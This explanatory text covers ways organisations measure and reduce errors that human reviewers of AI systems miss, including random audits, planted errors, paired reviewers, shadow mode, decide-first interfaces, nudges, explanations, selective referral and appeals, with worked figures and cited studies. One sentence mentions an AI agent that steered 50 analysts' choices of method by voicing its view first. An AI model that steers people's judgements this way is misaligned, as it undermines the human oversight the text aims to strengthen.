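An organisation that logs only the errors its reviewers caught can't tell how many they missed. To find out, it needs information that ordinary review doesn't produce, such as a second decision on the same case, or a record of whether reviewers caught an error planted on purpose. It can also change the reviewer's task so that fewer errors get through.

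### Random audits

In a random audit, the organisation selects cases at random, and a second person decides each one from the original evidence without seeing what the system or the first reviewer decided. A third person then settles the cases where the decisions differ.

Random selection matters because people tend to choose cases for reasons other than estimating the error rate. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Instead of checking everything, they preferred approaches such as focusing on borderline marks or on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Checking borderline marks is a sensible way to make grading fairer, but neither approach gives an error rate for the full set of answers.

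The second reviewer should not see the system's output because it can change how much evidence seems sufficient. Benk (2026) describes this effect in analysts who receive an AI's "match" before deciding for themselves. A reviewer who starts from the system's answer may accept weak evidence for it and undercount errors.

Auditors can still make the same mistakes as the system when its output is hidden from them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which software showed an AI's suggested diagnosis to some physicians and hid it from others. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they saw it and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they did not. The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). But an audit by the physicians who did not see the suggestion would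 have counted about two in five of the AI's mistakes as correct. Auditors can reduce this problem by collecting evidence the system never had, for example by phoning the claimant or waiting for a laboratory result.

Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of yes-or-no decisions, an auditor is wrong in 5%, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 68 times, but the system will be wrong in only about 19 of those. Without a third person to settle disagreements, the organisation would count all 68 as system errors and put the error rate at 6.8%, more than three times the true figure.

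An audit can sample more heavily from groups that would otherwise barely appear in it. For example, an insurer that decides 300,000 claims a month, 2% of them from people who recently moved house, could audit 300 claims from movers and 300 from everyone else.

| Group | Claims in the month | Claims audited | Errors found | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent movers | 6,000 | 300 | 90 | 30% |
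| Everyone else | 294,000 | 300 | 15 | 5% |

A simple random sample of 600 claims would have contained about 12 movers. Adding the two rows together would overstate the error rate at 17.5% (105 errors in 600 claims). The insurer has to weight each group's error rate by its share of all claims, which gives 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.5%.

Cases with high confidence scores deserve extra sampling for the same reason. In the earlier example where a person reviewed the 1,000 least confident cases out of 10,000, the other 9,000 still contained 174 errors. An audit of 1,000 of those would find about 19 errors. About nine of them would come from a small group that supplied only 22 of the audited cases, which would be a strong reason to check that group next.

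An audit is much less likely to find a small rise in errors in a group that nobody thought to sample separately, because detecting it requires a large sample. An audit also depends on the records the organisation has kept. In their 2026 framework for oversight, Gaube and colleagues say these records can fail because logs are incomplete, there is too little clinical detail, or totals hide important errors.

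### Planted errors

Some airports test their baggage screeners with software that inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. The screener responds as if the weapon were real, and a message then reveals the test. An employer can similarly test people who review a model's outputs by replacing some correct outputs with wrong ones and counting how many the reviewers notice.

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors. Their estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of:

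1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.136

The reviewers' true catch rate is therefore probably between about 46% and 74%. If they caught 90 real errors in the same period, there were an estimated 90 / 0.6 = 150 in total, so they missed about 60. The two ends of the range give a total between 122 and 194. Planting 200 errors would halve the margin of error on the catch rate.

This calculation assumes that planted errors and real ones are equally hard to see. Real errors are often harder, because people can only plant errors they have thought of, and a consistent error may have lasted because nobody thought of it. If the reviewers catch 60% of planted errors but only 30% of real ones, and they caught 90 real errors, the true total is 300, but the calculation gives 150. One remedy is to take errors that audits and appeals have uncovered and plant the same kinds in new cases.

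*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a protocol for planting errors in scientific work. Someone first works out the answer independently and keeps a verified copy, then introduces a single known error. The protocol compares a neutral instruction with an explicit instruction to audit, and requires the checker to recompute quantities from the inputs and quote the evidence for any discrepancy. Comparing the instructions is useful because people may look harder when they know they are being tested, so a scheduled test could overstate their everyday catch rate. The paper's main example comes from organic chemistry, and according to the paper, the method would need validation with clinical cases before being used in patient care.

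Planted errors also allow immediate feedback, which ordinary review seldom provides. Walter (2023) describes a 2022 experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which feedback improved people's performance and their ability to identify bias. Walter considers feedback promising where the algorithm, the task and the people stay the same. However, researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even when given an explanation of how the algorithm worked. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians also struggle to learn from outcomes that contradict an AI's suggestions. Its participants probably assumed that somebody had already validated the AI. A message saying "you missed a planted error" is harder to explain away than a patient who fails to recover, but these experiments did not test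 such messages.

Planting errors also makes errors less rare. If 1% of outputs are really wrong and the employer plants errors in another 4%, a reviewer sees an error about once in 20 cases instead of once in 100. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so planting may raise the catch rate for real errors. If it does, the measured rate would apply only while the planting continues. Reviewers also have to spend time on fake errors, and the software must restore the correct output after each test so that no claimant receives a planted refusal.

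The method tests the reviewers, but it doesn't measure how often the system is wrong unless the employer combines it with a count of real errors. Even so, measuring the catch rate is much better than not measuring it. One of the researchers behind the experiment on Greek teachers says in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". The researchers in The Parliament Magazine want the EU's AI Act to require such tests.

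### Two independent reviewers

Two people who check the same cases separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If 30 errors are half of the total, the total is 60:

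estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together they found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so about ten remain unseen. With numbers this small, chance alone could make the estimate too low, and the true total could be as high as about 70.

The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that the two reviewers find errors independently. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each obvious error and a 10% chance of catching each subtle one.

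| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each reviewer, on average | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Found by both, on average | 32 | 0.5 | 32.5 |

The formula gives 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62 errors. The reviewers found 57.5 between them, so they would conclude that four or five remain, when the real number is over 42. If neither reviewer could detect any of the subtle errors, those errors would have no effect on the estimate.

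Reviewers who specialise can cause the opposite mistake. If one checks only the arithmetic and the other only the dates, they will find few of the same errors, and the estimate will be too high.

The best pairs of reviewers have different training or different sources of evidence, but look for the same range of errors. Pairing a person with a second AI model could help, as long as the model doesn't get the same cases wrong as the system under review. With any pair, it is safest to assume that a low estimate of undetected errors covers only the kinds of errors people can detect.

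### Groups that a model serves badly

The automatic searches described earlier can flag groups of cases that seem to have unusually high error rates. Some groups will look bad by chance, so an organisation should test each flagged group again on fresh cases. If 100 groups with normal error rates produce five false alarms at the 5% level, retesting those five at the same level would reduce the expected number to 0.25.

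The second test also makes it easier to miss a real problem. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting one, both tests will flag a badly served group only 64% of the time. But the second sample needs to cover only a handful of groups, so the organisation can make it larger.

Staff overrides can also suggest groups to check. Gaube and colleagues recommend that senior clinicians and safety teams look every week or month for clusters of overrides and for changes after a software update. If claims staff overrule a model unusually often for people who have just moved house, the insurer has reason to find out why. The cluster might reflect staff prejudice rather than model error, so the insurer can use it to choose which cases to investigate, but not to conclude that the model is wrong.

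These methods don't help if the labels are wrong for the whole group. For example, a search that used medical costs as the labels would have found nothing wrong with the care-management algorithm.

### Running a new model in the background

Before replacing a model, engineers can run the new version on live cases without acting on its outputs. They call this shadow mode. It is an efficient way to compare the two models, because only cases where they disagree can affect the difference in accuracy.

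Suppose the old and new models give the same yes-or-no answer in 9,700 of 10,000 cases. Experts examine the other 300 and find that the new model is right in 180 and the old one in 120. The new model therefore makes 60 fewer errors, which lowers the error rate by 0.6 percentage points. Nobody had to label the 9,700 cases to find this out. The insurer should still break the result down by group. Suppose about 200 of the cases involve recent movers, and the models disagree on 40 of them. If the new model is right in only eight of those 40, it makes 24 more errors than the old one, raising the error rate for movers by about 12 percentage points even though the overall rate falls.

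Errors that both models make are among the 9,700 cases nobody checked. This limitation is serious when the models share a label or training data, as successive versions of a product usually do. Experts may also be unable to tell which model was right, for example when the old model rejected a loan.

Shadow mode also can't measure how a model's suggestions influence people, because it hides the suggestions from them. For this reason, the study of simulated consultations used hidden suggestions as a baseline. A hospital could measure the model's accuracy from hidden suggestions alone, but it would need to show suggestions to some physicians to learn whether they repeat the model's mistakes.

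### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is an interface feature that interrupts automatic acceptance of a system's answer, for instance by making people commit to their own answer before they see it. The best-known support comes from a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that forcing reduced over-reliance on AI in that study, but people rated it less favourably than interfaces that demanded less effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes from the same line of research that forcing works more reliably than explanations when people make single, separate decisions.

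Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, published in August 2026, similarly reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. The researchers had expected the effect to be weaker in experienced clinicians than in the public, and found that explanations shown first produced particularly strong deference among physicians.

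Schlicker and colleagues found no such benefit from answering first in their experiment with a failing heart-sound AI. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. The methods worked least well for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

These results may be compatible. Schlicker and colleagues had only 48 participants, so they could have missed a moderate benefit. Their task was also difficult, and participants soon doubted their own answers. Committing to an answer gives people something to compare with the advice, but it doesn't give them a reason to prefer their own answer when the two differ. Forcing probably helps most when people can work out the right answer but otherwise wouldn't try.

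Less over-reliance doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Suppose the invented listener from the heart-sound example, who is right 75% of the time alone, uses a system that is right 90% of the time and makes unrelated errors. The system is right and the listener wrong in 22.5% of cases, and the reverse is true in 7.5%.

| How often the listener switches to the system's answer when they disagree | Final accuracy |
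|---|---|
| 60%, whoever is right | 84.0% |
| 30%, whoever is right | 79.5% |
| 60% if the system is right, 30% if it is wrong | 86.3% |

Having people decide before they see the system's advice could halve the number of wrong answers they accept and still lower their accuracy from 84% to 79.5%, because they would also reject more good advice. An employer testing such a feature should therefore measure final accuracy as well as how often people accept wrong advice.

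A related approach is to place human checks before anyone knows the result. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) applies this to social science done with AI. Researchers approve choices of data and method before the software shows any estimates, so they can't choose a method for the result it gives. The paper has no data on how long people spent at each check or what they looked at, so it supports the workflow as a whole and not a specific claim about attention. The checks would also be less effective against an agent like the one that steered 50 analysts' choices of method, since that agent usually gave its view before the analyst had expressed one.

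### Warnings, ratings and traffic lights

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any option. Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who also ran the earlier ChatGPT trial in Pakistan, tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (posted June 2026). Seventy-two physicians who had trained in using AI evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

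Physicians in the treatment group saw a general cue, ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and two cues specific to each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived the case-specific cues by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. The control group saw only the recommendations. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

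This is good evidence that the package worked in this setting, though the benefit could be anywhere from slight to large. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light is also more than a nudge, because it adds assessments from three other models. It would help as long as those models detect the error. They may detect an error that researchers planted in one model's answer more easily than one that all four models share. If all four share the error, the light could turn green beside a wrong diagnosis and make the physician more confident in it.

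Simple warnings also have some support. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias. A warning is easy to add, but it applies equally to right and wrong outputs, so it doesn't help a reviewer decide which ones to examine.

A more specific method is to show the system's uncertainty about each case. In a randomised trial, 30 pharmacists checked medications in a mock online task with two kinds of AI help. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* reports that wrong advice lowered accuracy when the AI gave only its answer. An AI that also showed its uncertainty protected pharmacists against bad advice to approve the wrong medication, and they decided faster. However, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware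 AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* reports that pharmacists who saw the uncertainty were more likely to reject a correctly filled prescription, even when the AI suggested accepting it. This may be a good trade for a pharmacy, since a wrong rejection usually leads to a second check and a wrong approval can poison someone. Like the traffic light, the display is only as reliable as the number it is based on.

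### Explanations that persuade

Written explanations are the most popular proposal for helping reviewers, but experiments give them rather weak support. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw recommendations with written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, both groups with AI outperformed the people working alone. Compared with bare recommendations, the written reasons made evaluators follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions.

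Evaluators agreed more with reasons that were persuasive and consistent across criteria. A language model can write such reasons for a wrong recommendation as easily as for a right one, so these qualities don't reliably indicate whether the advice is correct. Lane and colleagues also warn that the explanations may have led people to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential.

In other experiments, too, explanations did little to protect people from wrong AI advice. *From Text to Trust* (2025) gave people analysis written by a language model while they predicted incomes and criminal reoffending, and found no significant difference in accuracy or in reliance on wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made more wrong decisions when they saw wrong suggestions than when they saw none, whether the suggestions came as labels, written reasoning or highlighted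 text. With labels alone, tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions the AI got wrong, and online participants on 75.5%.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues suggest why the benefits of explaining an AI's answers are so elusive. They asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help, and randomly assigned some of them to see an explanation of which features had driven its answer. Understanding the AI better was directly associated with accepting fewer wrong answers. But it also made people trust the AI's competence more and hold it more responsible for the decision, and both were associated with accepting more wrong answers. Because trust and the sense of responsibility were not randomly assigned, the evidence for these intermediate steps is weaker than the evidence for the effect of an explanation itself.

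Explanations help when they make an answer quick to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations, which leave some of the work to the user, reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions in tests with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. People can verify answers to these tasks on the screen, for example by adding up the lengths along a path, but they can rarely do so for a diagnosis or a prediction about reoffending.

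More detail can also make checking slower. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied people who checked the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but consequential errors when they used the existing display, which showed a long list of the agent's steps with summaries in between. A link to the relevant line of the receipt would probably help an insurance clerk more than three paragraphs about why the claim looks suspicious.

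Automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis, as Jovchevski and colleagues note from Parasuraman and Manzey's review. A hospital could therefore have its system show "raised white-cell count, new fever" and leave out "start antibiotics". Decisions would take somewhat longer, and physicians could still overlook a finding that the system failed to list.

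### Sending fewer cases to people

An organisation with limited staff can send some cases to people and let the system decide the rest. The clerk who had 2.4 minutes for each of 200 files would have 12 minutes for each if only 40 needed review.

Whether this catches more errors depends on which cases reach the clerk. Suppose the 200 files are typical of a workload with 100 errors. Reviewers who check every file quickly catch 30% of the errors, while reviewers who check a fifth of the files properly catch 70% of the errors in that fifth.

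| Share of all errors that are in the referred fifth | Errors caught out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 56 |
| 60% | 42 |
| 43% | 30 |
| 20% (no better than choosing at random) | 14 |

Referral is better than quick review of everything if the referred fifth of cases contains more than 43% of the errors. Referring the cases with low confidence scores can easily meet this threshold for ordinary mistakes on difficult cases. It doesn't work for consistent errors with high scores, because those cases never reach a person. With quick review of everything, the clerk had at least a small chance of noticing them.

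*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested selective prediction with clinicians who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. Each clinician assessed three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other group, the AI withheld its inaccurate predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you". Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that there was nothing to find, which would be an omission error.

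Selective referral had an advantage in the experiment that it won't have in practice, because the researchers knew which predictions were wrong and withheld exactly those. A working system has to rely on its confidence scores, so it would withhold some correct predictions and display some wrong ones. Clinicians might trust the displayed predictions more because the system appeared to be withholding the unreliable ones.

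The organisation can make referral safer by also referring some cases whatever their score, such as those with severe consequences or those from an unfamiliar type of scanner. It can also audit a random sample of the cases that the system handles without human review. Without that sample, it would have no way to notice that the scores had stopped identifying the errors.

### Appeals and incident reports

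People affected by a decision often know things that no reviewer does. A claimant knows that the flood happened, and a patient knows that the pain began before the date in the record. Through appeals, the organisation can collect this evidence at little cost, without its staff having to suspect a problem first.

Cigna's internal estimate of 5% suggests that few people appeal, but even a small number of appeals can reveal a fault. If a fault wrongly refuses 50 claims a day and 5% of those claimants appeal, the insurer will receive about 75 extra appeals a month. If it normally receives 300 a month, give or take about 17, the increase will stand out in the first month, or sooner if staff record that the extra appeals come from people who have just moved house. If only one claimant in a thousand appeals, there will be one or two extra appeals a month, and nobody will notice.

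The insurer gets this warning only if somebody counts the reversals. If the appeals department just corrects each decision and closes the file, it helps 75 people but leaves the fault in place. Staff need to record the model version and the reason for each reversal, then pass both to the people who maintain the system. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who uses patients' reports to require that a model be retrained. They also list late reports, incomplete data and records that can't be traced between systems as common failures.

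Staff may also stop reporting a fault because they get used to it and no longer treat it as one, which Gaube and colleagues refer to as the "normalisation of deviance". Claims staff who subtract three points from every windscreen score may never tell the engineers, so the next employee or piece of software to use the score will not correct for the error.

Appeals also give a distorted picture of a system's errors. People don't appeal against an overpayment or a loan they should not have received, so an organisation that corrects only what people complain about will become more lenient without becoming more accurate. Patients can't see that their risk score is slightly wrong, so they don't complain either. Some people never see the notice, as happened in Michigan, and others lack the time or confidence to object. To estimate the error rate, the organisation therefore has to check a random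 sample of the decisions that nobody contested, because the share of appeals that succeed does not measure it.

### What each method can and cannot detect

The methods fail in different ways, so an organisation can use one to catch errors that another misses. An error could still escape all of them if the system does not flag it and it looks normal to both the reviewers and the affected person.

| Method | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
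|---|---|---|
| Random audit by a second person | The error rate in each sampled group, including errors with high confidence scores | Errors that the auditor also makes, and small rises in groups nobody sampled separately |
| Planted errors | How often reviewers miss the kinds of error planted | Kinds of error nobody thought to plant |
| Two independent reviewers | Errors that one of them missed, and roughly how many similar ones remain | Errors that neither can see |
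| Search for badly served groups | Groups with high error rates in labelled data | Groups missing from the data, and errors in the labels |
| New model in the background | Cases in which the new model does better or worse than the old one | Errors that both models make, and how people will respond to the new one |
| Deciding first, nudges and explanations | Errors for which the reviewer has evidence and might not have used it | Errors that leave no evidence in front of the reviewer |
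| Sending selected cases to people | Errors among the cases sent | Errors with high confidence scores, unless other rules or an audit pick them up |
| Appeals and incident reports | Harmful errors that people notice and are able to contest | Errors in people's favour, and errors that look normal to those affected |
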